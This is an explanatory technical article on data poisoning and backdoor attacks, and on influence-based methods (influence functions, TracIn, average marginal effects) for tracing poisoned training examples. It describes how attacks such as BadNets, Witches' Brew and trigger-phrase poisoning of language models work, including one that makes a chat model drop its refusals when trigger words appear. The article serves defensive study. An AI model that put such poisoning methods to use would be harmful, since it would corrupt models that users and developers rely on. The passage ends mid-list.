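# Pairwise influence for finding poisoned and triggered training examples: how it works and where its cost limits use

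## What are poisoned and triggered training examples, and why trace a prediction back to them?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. These are called poisoned examples, or poison for short. Many such attacks install a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a sentence. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the attack.

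Pairwise influence is an estimate of how much one training example changes the model's output on another example. Defenders who have found a bad prediction can rank the training examples by their influence on it and look for poisoned ones near the top. If they only suspect that the dataset is poisoned, they can score the training examples' influence on each other and look for a group whose members support one another.

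### How one example acts on a model

A neural network is a function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training sets them with the help of a loss function, which measures how far the network's output on an example is from that example's label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe training as a search for the parameters that make the sum of the losses over all training examples as small as possible. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so practitioners use gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. One training step moves every parameter a little way against the gradient:

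$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha_k \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the parameter vector after $k$ steps, $\alpha_k$ is the step size, and $z_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ training examples with its label. In practice each step averages over a small random batch, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Every example, poisoned or not, contributes its own gradient to the sum in the same way, and influence scores are built from these per-example gradients.

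### Three attacks

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, sort attacks by what the attacker must do once the model is in use. A backdoor attack works only if someone puts the trigger into the input, while a training-only attack relies entirely on altered training data.

BadNets is the standard backdoor attack on image classifiers. Gu and colleagues took 8,612 images of US traffic signs and added copies of some stop-sign images with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. They labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. The detector trained on this data classed 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office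 and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A person who looked through those training images would see stop signs with the wrong label. Clean-label poisons lack that clue because their labels are correct. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that targets one chosen image at a time, for example to make the model classify a photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker starts with a picture of a dog and adjusts its pixels until the network's internal activations on it nearly match those on the fish, while penalizing visible change. A human still sees a dog and labels it as one. When the victim retrains the network's last layer, the boundary between the classes turns to keep the altered dog on the dog side. The fish ends up on that side too because it is close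 to the altered dog in the network's internal space.

A single poison was enough in all 1,099 trials, and overall test accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because only the last layer was retrained, and it had 2,048 trainable weights for 1,801 training examples, so the model could fit every example. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a single poison failed because the early layers adjusted and moved it back among the other images of its class. They then used about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the chosen image, and got a bird classed as a dog about 60% of the time.

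In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) made clean-label poisoning work on large networks trained from scratch. They altered correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient from training on the attacker's chosen image with the wrong label. Each training step that lowers the loss on the poisons then also lowers the loss on the attacker's wrong answer. With 0.1% of the ImageNet training images altered, and no pixel value changed by more than 8, the attack succeeded against ResNet-34, a common image classifier. Their example is a security system that classifies luggage images. People have checked the training labels and validation results look normal, but the system misclassifies the attacker's own bag.

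In language models, the trigger can be an ordinary phrase. Instruction tuning fine-tunes a language model on many tasks, each written as an instruction with an example answer. Some of these examples come from outside contributors, who may include an attacker. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained models on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, with 100 poisoned examples spread over five of them. Each poisoned example was a negative text that mentioned "James Bond", with its label changed to positive. They then put the name into negative texts from 13 tasks absent from training. A 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of those texts as positive, and its accuracy on regular inputs did not drop.

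A clean-label version reached 55.6% with the same number of poisons. For this version, Wan and colleagues chose positive texts that repeated the phrase and that another language model tended to misclassify as negative. Even searching for the phrase can fail, because poisons may share no words with the trigger. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) gives the example "J flows brilliant is great".

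A trigger can cause more serious behaviour than a wrong sentiment label. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless trigger words followed them. In separate pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor that made models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish.

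The defender therefore has few direct checks. Validation accuracy barely changes, poisoned examples with correct labels pass inspection, and searching for the trigger requires already knowing it. But an attack is useful to the attacker only if it produces a wrong output on some input, so tracing starts from that output when the defender has observed it.

### What the defender knows, and what tracing requires

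Once someone notices a bad prediction, the defender has a target input, which is the input whose prediction needs explaining. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) uses the term "poison forensics" for tracing such an input back to the training examples responsible. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists two ways target inputs turn up. Users or operators notice something odd in a deployed system, such as a permission system that grants administrator access to an unknown user, or the developer's own testers provoke the failure before release. This approach needs at least one target input. Witches' Brew leaves only one to find, whereas a defender who has recognised a trigger can make as many as needed by adding it to other inputs.

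Influence-based tracing needs the complete training data, including the poisons, and the model's weights, because it computes gradients at those weights. Some victims therefore can't use it. Gu and colleagues considered a company that sends its dataset to an outside trainer or downloads a finished model from a public repository. That company has the weights and perhaps a clean copy of the data, but someone else has the poisons.

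Some methods also need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An experiment by Wan and colleagues shows why it can matter when you measure, although they filtered examples by loss and didn't use influence scores. They discarded the training examples with the highest loss. They had to discard 6.3% of the training set to remove half the poisons when the model had trained for two epochs, but 53.2% when it had trained for six, because by then the model had fitted the poisons and their losses were low. An example with a very low loss usually has a small gradient too, so a defender who kept only the final weights may have lost much of the signal.

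In the other case, the defender suspects a dataset but has no bad prediction to trace. Perhaps part of the data came from an untrusted contributor, or the developer wants to screen everything before release. The defender still needs the training data and a model trained on it, but has no target input to rank examples against. The remaining option is all-pairs influence, which is pairwise influence computed between every two training examples. The defender expects poisons that produce the same behaviour to score highly on each other. For 50,000 examples, this means computing about 1.25 billion pairs, compared with 50,000 for a single target input. The defender must also decide how much clean data to sacrifice without knowing whether an attack took place, a difficulty that Wan and colleagues raise about defences in general.

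### How to measure success

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. Suppose a defender ranks all 20 examples in a training set by their influence on a bad prediction, and the four poisoned ones rank 1st, 2nd, 5th and 10th. Precision and recall depend on how many of the top-ranked examples the defender flags.

| Examples flagged, from the top | Poisons among them | Precision | Recall |
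|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 100% |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes the whole ranking in one number without a cut-off. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each rank where a poison appears, which here gives (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. On a large dataset, a random ranking's score is about equal to the fraction of examples that are poisoned, so with 500 poisons among 50,000 images it is about 0.01.

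Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of clean examples flagged by mistake. When poisons are rare, this area can make a detector look better than it is. In one test by Li and colleagues, with 125 poisons among 50,000 images, an existing influence method had an area of 0.94. At the threshold they used, it found 96.8% of the poisons with a precision of 0.9%, so it flagged more than 13,000 clean images along with 121 poisons.

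Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the defender in the example tries 50 inputs with the trigger and 48 produce the attacker's output, the rate is 96%. Suppose the defender then removes the top five examples, which include three of the four poisons, and retrains the model. If 30 of the 50 inputs still produce the attacker's output, the rate has fallen to 60%, but the backdoor remains. Souly and colleagues measure both this rate and clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. They also test phrases that resemble the trigger, to see how specific the backdoor is to the exact trigger.

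### Why finding some of the poisons may not be enough

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured how much of a poisoned set a developer has to find. They used a simple BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They took 500 training images, 1% of the total, turned a small patch in the bottom right corner of each one white, and changed its label to class zero. To simulate a developer who had found some or all of these images, they deleted a random share of the 500, from 10% to 100%, and retrained the model from scratch. When they deleted less than 80%, retraining did not improve the model's performance on images with the patch. Li and colleagues cite this result to show that even a basic backdoor survives when half of the manipulated data is removed.

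If a defender removes only some of the poisons, the rest still teach the model to associate the patch with the wrong class. Someone who deletes personal data for privacy reasons knows exactly which records to delete, and retraining without them gives the right model by definition. A defender with a partial list of poisons has no such guarantee, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also points out. Goel and colleagues suggest that the identified poisons might help detect the others, but warn that, in theory, this is unlikely to work when the identified set is small and the manipulation subtle.

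One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned examples were known. It shrinks the weights that are unusually important for those known examples. However, it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 3 on CIFAR-100, and it did nothing against a different manipulation, in which the researchers swapped labels between two classes.

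The 80% figure comes from particular attacks, and other experiments gave different results. In the "James Bond" experiment, Wan and colleagues discarded the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss, which removed half of the poisons. After retraining, the misclassification rate was 35.2%, compared with 92.8% without the filter, so the attack still worked in part. Li and colleagues, who ran BadNets on the same two image datasets, report that they could remove the backdoor without identifying every poison. One plausible explanation is that their attack had few poisons to spare, since it needed 350 on CIFAR-100 to work at all. This explanation is incomplete, because Goel and colleagues saw similar trends with only 0.2% of the training data poisoned. Li and colleagues had to remove nearly all the poisons when the trigger was spread invisibly over the whole image.

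The oddest result came from the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10. The method of Li and colleagues found only 19.4% of the 500 poisons, yet retraining without the flagged examples brought the attack success rate to zero. When they removed the other 80.6% instead, the rate stayed at 100%. They conclude that a few of the poisons cause nearly all of the attack's effect and that influence scores identify them. The comparison is not quite even, because precision was 3.3%, so the first removal also took out roughly 2,800 clean images while the second took out none. Even so, the detector would have looked like a failure if judged by recall alone, without measuring the attack success rate after retraining.

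## How is the influence of one training example on one prediction computed?

The most direct way to learn what a training example contributed to a prediction is to train the model again without it. The leave-one-out effect is the difference this makes to the model's output on the target input:

$$\Delta_i = f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the parameter vector after training on the whole dataset, $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the one after training on everything except example $z_i$, and $f$ is a measure of the model's output on the target input, such as the loss, the score of one class or the margin between two classes.

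Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the leave-one-out effect back to work on linear regression by the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion. The method works for any kind of model, but scoring a whole dataset of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs, or 50,001 runs for 50,000 images. One run for each image is often too few, because neural networks are trained with random starting weights and a random order of examples, so two runs on identical data give different outputs. To separate the effect of one example from this noise, the defender has to average over repeated runs, and halving the error takes four times as many runs.

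### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. The technique estimates how a prediction would change if one example counted slightly more in training, then extrapolates to removing that example entirely.

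Let $J(\theta)$ be the quantity that training minimises, which is the sum of the losses on all examples plus any penalty on large weights. Now give example $z_i$ an extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become a function of that weight:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)$$

When $\epsilon = 0$, this is the original model. When $\epsilon = -1$, the extra term cancels the example's loss in $J$, which is equivalent to removing the example.

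At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every value of $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term gives the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $\hat\theta$, multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. The second term leaves the gradient of the example's loss. Solving for the rate of movement gives

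$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

The chain rule then turns a movement of the parameters into a change in the output on the target input:

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence function: minus the target gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the training gradient. To estimate the effect of removal, multiply by $\epsilon = -1$, which cancels the minus sign:

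$$\Delta_i \approx \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

Koh and Liang average the losses, while this version sums them. With averaging, removing an example means giving it a weight of $-1/n$, and the Hessian is $n$ times smaller, so the estimate is the same. Their $f$ is the loss on the target input. *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) follows the same steps but uses the model's score for a chosen label as $f$, as does the worked example below.

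The training gradient is the example's push on the parameters, and it is larger when the model fits the example badly. The target gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts the push into a change in the parameters. If moving the parameters in some direction would raise the loss on many examples, the loss curves steeply in that direction and the parameters hardly move. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points.

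The middle factor, the inverse Hessian, can change whether a training example appears to help or hurt a prediction. In a test on a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving it out made every training image of a 7 appear to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. With the full formula, many of the 7s turned out to make recognition harder. The Hessian of a network with millions of parameters is far too large to write down and invert, so practical methods approximate the inverse's effect, which is the main reason they need so much computation.

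### Sign conventions

In the removal form above, a negative value means that removing the example lowers the output, so the example was raising it. If $f$ is the model's score for the attacker's chosen class, a defender looks for the examples with the most negative values.

Papers use different sign conventions for influence. Koh and Liang's score measures the effect of adding weight to a training example, so its sign is the opposite of a score for removing the example. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd assign positive influence to examples whose presence lowers the loss on the target input, which they call proponents. They call examples that raise the loss opponents.

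When influence is measured on the loss, it also depends on the label used to compute that loss. A poison that makes the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign lowers the loss for the label "speed limit" and usually raises it for "stop". The poison is therefore a proponent under the first label and usually an opponent under the second. If a defender sorts the training examples in the wrong order for the chosen label, the poisons will be at the bottom of the list.

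### What the derivation assumes

The derivation starts from a gradient of zero, so training must have converged to an optimum. It also requires an invertible Hessian, which Koh and Liang guarantee by assuming that $J$ is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Finally, it assumes that removing the example is a small change. The slope at $\epsilon = 0$ is exact under the other assumptions, but the estimate extrapolates linearly from there to $\epsilon = -1$.

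Neural networks break these assumptions. Engineers often stop training early, and a network with more parameters than examples usually has directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. The common remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian and has the same effect as a penalty on large weights. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum, the gradient left over from early stopping shifts the parameters by approximately the same amount for every training example, so it does not change which examples rank first.

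They tested this with a convolutional network of 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits. The network had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and they set $\lambda$ to 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but the network was tiny, and they measured the "actual" changes by continuing training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps, which is an easier test than retraining from a new random start.

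The loss must also have useful second derivatives. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss function has a sharp corner, it overestimated the changes considerably. Rounding off the corner in the calculation brought the correlation between predicted and actual changes to 0.95.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the straight-line estimate loses accuracy as the extra weight on an example grows. They used a logistic regression model on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, because it has a single optimum that they could compute accurately. As they increased the extra weight, the ranking from the inverse-Hessian formula agreed less and less with the ranking from re-optimising the model.

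### A model with four training examples

A model small enough to solve by hand shows what the estimate gets right. Take a linear model with two weights, whose score for an input is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. A positive score means class $+1$ and a negative score means class $-1$. The first feature carries the real information, and the second is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

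$$J(\theta) = \tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{4}(\theta^\top x_j - y_j)^2 + \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2.$$

There are two clean examples, A and B, and two identical poisons. Each poison is a copy of B with the trigger added and the label switched.

| Example | Features | Label | Score after training | Gradient of its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | +1 | +0.364 | (−0.636, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.364 | (−0.636, 0) |
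| Each poison | (−1, 1) | +1 | +0.545 | (0.455, −0.455) |

The Hessian is the sum of $x_j x_j^\top$ over the four examples plus the identity matrix, which comes from the penalty:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}5 & -2\\ -2 & 3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{11}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 2\\ 2 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $H^{-1}$ by the sum of $y_j x_j$, which is $(0, 2)$, gives the fitted weights $(4/11, 10/11)$, or about $(0.364, 0.909)$. The backdoor works, since adding the trigger to the correctly classified input $(-1, 0)$ turns it into $(-1, 1)$ and changes its score from $-0.364$ to $+0.545$.

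With that triggered input as the target, the target gradient is the input itself, $(-1, 1)$, because the score is linear in the weights. For half squared error, a training example's gradient is its error times its input, which for a poisoned example is $-5/11$ times $(-1, 1)$. Multiplying this by $H^{-1}$ gives the estimated shift in the weights from removing one poisoned example, $(0.041, -0.124)$, and the dot product of that shift with the target gradient is $-0.165$. For either clean example, the shift is $(-0.174, -0.116)$ and the product is $+0.058$. Training on the clean examples makes the model associate a negative first feature with class $-1$, so removing one raises the triggered score.

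With a model this small, the true answers take only a few more lines of algebra.

| Examples removed | Estimated change in the triggered score | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | +0.058 | +0.080 |
| One poison | −0.165 | −0.260 |
| Both poisons | −0.331 (the two estimates added) | −1.212 |

The estimate ranks the effects of single removals correctly. Both poisons support the triggered prediction, both clean examples oppose it, and the poisons have the larger effect. However, the estimate understates every effect because it uses the Hessian of the full dataset. Removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the weights move further than the estimate predicts.

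*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by dividing each estimate by $1-h$, where $h$ measures how much of the resistance in an example's own direction comes from that example. For this model $h = x^\top H^{-1}x$, which is 4/11 for a poisoned example and 3/11 for a clean one. Dividing the estimates by 7/11 and 8/11 respectively gives exactly $-0.260$ and $+0.080$. The correction is exact here because the curvature of a squared error is the same everywhere, but it is an approximation in other models.

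The divisor lies between 0 and 1, so ordinary influence functions, which omit it, usually underestimate the effect. If $h$ is similar for all examples, every estimate is too small by about the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Rubinstein and Hopkins compared both versions with retraining on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, using logistic regression on fixed features and removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. On most of the datasets, the ordinary estimate was too small but rose with the true effect. On a dataset of cats and dogs, it also ranked the removed subsets incorrectly, while the corrected estimate remained accurate.

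They also poisoned the training set by adding a test image with the wrong label, for example a car labelled as a truck. The corrected formula predicted the effect of removing that image much better. However, they do not expect it to be a secure general defence against poisoning, and all their tests used logistic regression.

### Copies hide each other

The row for both poisons shows a larger problem, which computing single removals more accurately can't solve. The exact single effects add up to only $-0.519$, less than half of the true joint effect. After one poison is removed, the triggered input still scores $+0.286$, so the backdoor survives. Removing the second poison lowers the score by another 0.952, to $-0.667$. The two poisons are identical, but the first removal seems to matter little because the model still learns the same thing from the remaining copy.

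More copies make this worse. The table shows the same model with one, two or ten identical poisons.

| Number of poisons | Triggered score | Estimate for each poison | Estimate for each clean example | Exact change if all poisons go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.286 | −0.408 | +0.082 | −0.952 |
| 2 | +0.545 | −0.165 | +0.058 | −1.212 |
| 10 | +0.884 | −0.011 | +0.017 | −1.550 |

Each poison's influence score shrinks as the attacker adds more poisons, even though the backdoor gets stronger. With seven or more copies, each clean example has a larger influence in absolute value than each poison. Sorting by signed influence still ranks the poisons first in this model, but the gap between them and the clean examples has nearly closed. In a real dataset, with thousands of clean examples and noise in every estimate, that gap could easily disappear.

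Larger models show the same effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the influence of a group of related examples often exceeds the sum of its members' individual influences. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022), an attack on CIFAR-10 left many poisons with leave-one-out effects close to those of clean images, so even a perfect estimate of those effects would not have revealed them. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds second-order terms that account for the joint removal of a group, which brings the estimates closer to the true group effects on linear models. However, the defender has to know which group to test, and that is usually what they are trying to find out.

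A small group of similar examples can still have high influence scores. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They first deleted 20 children who had not returned, leaving four children in the training set, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. Three of them pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed the other way. One likely reason the three similar examples did not hide one another is that the model could not fit their pattern closely from so few examples, so each kept a large gradient.

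### When the model fits everything

The penalty on large weights is necessary in the four-example model. Without it, the weights $(1, 2)$ fit all four labels exactly, so every error and every gradient is zero. The influence function then gives zero for poisons and clean examples alike, even though the triggered input scores $+1$.

The formula's result is correct. Removing any one of the four examples leaves three that still determine the same weights, so each leave-one-out effect is zero. The effect of the poisons appears only when they are removed together. If gradient descent then starts from zero weights and trains only on A and B, the second weight stays at zero and the triggered input scores $-1$.

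Large networks approach this state late in training, which is why the poisons in Wan and colleagues' experiment were harder to find after six epochs than after two. With the usual classification loss, the gradients never vanish completely, so examples can still be ranked, but the ranking depends on the small gradients that remain.

### Gradient similarity and TracIn

Suppose the model takes one more step of gradient descent, with step size $\alpha$, on example $z_i$ alone. The parameters move by $-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)$. For a small step, the output on the target input changes by

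$$f(\theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)) - f(\theta) \approx -\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta).$$

This is gradient similarity. If $f$ is the loss on the target input, the score is positive when the two gradients point in a similar direction, in which case a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the target. The expression is the influence function with $\alpha$ in place of the inverse Hessian, so no matrix has to be inverted. As the damping term $\lambda$ grows, the inverse of the damped Hessian approaches $1/\lambda$ times the identity matrix, and the influence function turns into gradient similarity.

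In the four-example model with the penalty, one step on a poison raises the triggered score by $0.909\alpha$ and one step on a clean example lowers it by $0.636\alpha$. The signs are the reverse of those in the removal table because the step adds training on the example. The ranking is unchanged, but the poisons stand out less. A clean example's effect is 70% as large as a poison's, compared with 35% under the influence function. The inverse Hessian gives extra weight to the second feature because only the poisons and the penalty constrain it, and gradient similarity omits this weighting.

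Gradient similarity at the end of training still fails when the gradients are zero. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up the same quantity over the whole of training, in a method called TracIn. Each time the model trains on an example, the loss on the target input goes up or down a little. TracIn credits that change to the example:

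$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i,z_t) = \sum_{k\,:\,z_i \text{ used at step } k} \alpha_k\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta_k)^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_t,\theta_k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the target input with a label, and $\theta_k$ and $\alpha_k$ are the parameters and the step size at step $k$. If a step averages over a batch of $b$ examples, each example's credit for that step is multiplied by $1/b$. A training example with a positive total is called a proponent. If each step used one example and its credit were the exact reduction in the target's loss at that step, the credits of all training examples would add up to the total reduction in that loss over training.

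For the four-example model without the penalty, this method recovers the information that the final weights had lost. Training starts from zero weights, before the model has fitted anything. A first step on a poison raises the triggered score by $2\alpha$, and a first step on a clean example lowers it by $\alpha$. If training continues with very small steps until the fit is exact, each poison contributes a total of $+2$ and each clean example $-1.5$. The four totals add up to $+1$, the final triggered score.

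Both poisons get full credit, although removing either one would change nothing. Garima and colleagues give this as an argument for TracIn over leave-one-out scores, which fail when a dataset contains copies or near-copies. But a TracIn score doesn't predict what deleting an example would do, because it records the immediate effect of each step, whether or not other examples would have produced the same behaviour.

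Few developers save the weights after every step, so the practical version uses a handful of checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z_i,z_t) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \alpha_c\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta_c)^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_t,\theta_c)$$

Now $\theta_c$ is the parameter vector at the $c$-th of $C$ saved checkpoints. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and that between one checkpoint and the next the step size stays constant and the model sees every training example exactly once. Other optimisers, such as Adam, update the parameters differently, so the step-by-step formula should change to match, although Garima and colleagues expect the checkpoint version to keep its form.

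They tested each approximation separately on an MNIST classifier with 240,000 parameters. Over individual training steps, the predicted change in loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change, so using the slope to estimate each step's effect adds little error. The choice of checkpoints matters more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one, because gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened. They advise taking checkpoints from when the loss is falling steadily and skipping the first, erratic stretch. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

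For poisoned data, the useful checkpoints are therefore the ones saved while the model was learning the backdoor, and the defender does not know in advance which those are. In a test on CIFAR-10 with deliberately mislabelled images, Garima and colleagues found that an early checkpoint put more mislabelled deer and frogs at the top of the list, while a later one put more mislabelled trucks there. This was probably because the model learned those classes at different times.

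Gradient similarity and the influence function ranked the examples in the same order in the four-example model, but they can disagree. In the FashionMNIST experiments of Li, Zhao and colleagues, the ranking by the effect of one gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by the inverse-Hessian formula. Measuring the effect after five steps gave nearly the same ranking as measuring it after one. They explain that gradient similarity estimates the effect of taking one more step on an example, while an influence function estimates the effect of changing the example's weight and letting the model reach a new optimum. Two defenders who use different scores can therefore get different lists of suspects from the same model and the same bad prediction, even if both calculate correctly.

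## When a bad prediction is known, does ranking by influence find the poisons?

Researchers test this by poisoning a dataset, training a model on it, and ranking the training examples by influence on a triggered input to see how high the poisons rank. In their standard forms, influence functions and gradient similarity have a poor record on image classifiers. They did fairly well in a lenient 2021 test on handwritten characters, but influence functions missed nearly all the poisons on CIFAR-10 in 2022 and again in 2026. Two other approaches worked on CIFAR-10. One trains thousands of models on random parts of the data, and the other compares examples without regard to how well the model fits them.

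### Handwritten characters, averaged over 20 models

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. To poison the training set, they added a trigger to 100 of the 0s and labelled them as 1s. They then added the trigger to 100 test images of 0s and computed how much each training image influenced the network's prediction for each one. They repeated the test on CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, with about 800 training images and triggered As labelled as Bs.

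They compared influence functions, TracIn (computed both step by step and from checkpoints), gradient similarity, and gradient cosine, which is gradient similarity divided by the lengths of the two gradients. They also included Representer Point Selection, which compares two examples' activations in the last hidden layer and multiplies the result by a weight derived from the training example's loss. They averaged each score's results over 20 models trained with different starting weights and data orders.

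On MNIST, the poisons had a higher average influence than the clean images of either class under every score. On CoMNIST, only the two TracIn variants and gradient cosine separated them. (The paper's introduction lists gradient cosine among the failures on CoMNIST, but its results section and figure caption list it among the successes.)

This test was easy to pass because about a tenth of the MNIST training images were poisoned, and Karthikeyan and Søgaard compared group averages, not individual ranks. A group can have a high average while many of its members rank below clean images, so a defender can't tell from this result how many of the first hundred suspects would be poisons.

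### Twenty poisons in CIFAR-10

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, by Lin, Zhang and colleagues, reports a harder test from 2022. They added a 5-by-5-pixel red square to 20 of almost 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gave those 20 the attacker's label. They trained a ResNet-9, a small image classifier, and used an influence function to rank the training images by their effect on the average loss over 20 triggered test images.

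Only two of the 20 poisons were among the top 190 images. A random selection of 190 would contain 0.08 poisons on average, so the ranking was better than chance. But a defender who deleted all 190 would lose 188 clean images and leave 18 poisons in place.

A more accurate influence function would probably not have fixed the ranking, because the exact leave-one-out effects of many poisons were close to those of clean images. Lin and colleagues measured these effects by training 39 models, each without one image. They left out the ten highest-ranked images, the ten lowest-ranked and all the remaining poisons. Because they trained only one model per image, some of the measured differences must be training noise.

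### Training on random subsets

To fix this, they stopped asking how much one image adds to the complete dataset. In a similar experiment with 50 poisons, they could discard up to half of the training data at random without changing the model's score for the attacker's label. The score collapsed at some point as they reduced the remaining data from 50% to 10%. An individual poison must therefore make a difference in some smaller subsets, where few other poisons remain to produce the same effect.

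Lin and colleagues define the average marginal effect of training example $i$ as

$$\mathrm{AME}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\,\big].$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data without example $i$, and $U(S)$ is the score for the wrong label when a model trained on $S$ sees the target input. To form $S$, an inclusion rate $p$ is picked at random, for example from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and each example is then included with probability $p$. If $p$ is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value, a game-theory measure of each player's contribution to a joint result.

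Computing this separately for every example would take far too many models. Instead, they train one collection of models on random subsets and use it for all examples at once:

1. For model $m$, record $y_m$, its score for the wrong label on the target input.
2. For every training example $i$, set $X_{mi}$ to $1/p$ if the model's subset included it and to $-1/(1-p)$ if not. With this scaling, each column averages zero at every inclusion rate, so one example's presence isn't confused with another's.
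3. Fit the scores as a weighted sum of the columns, with a penalty on the size of the weights:

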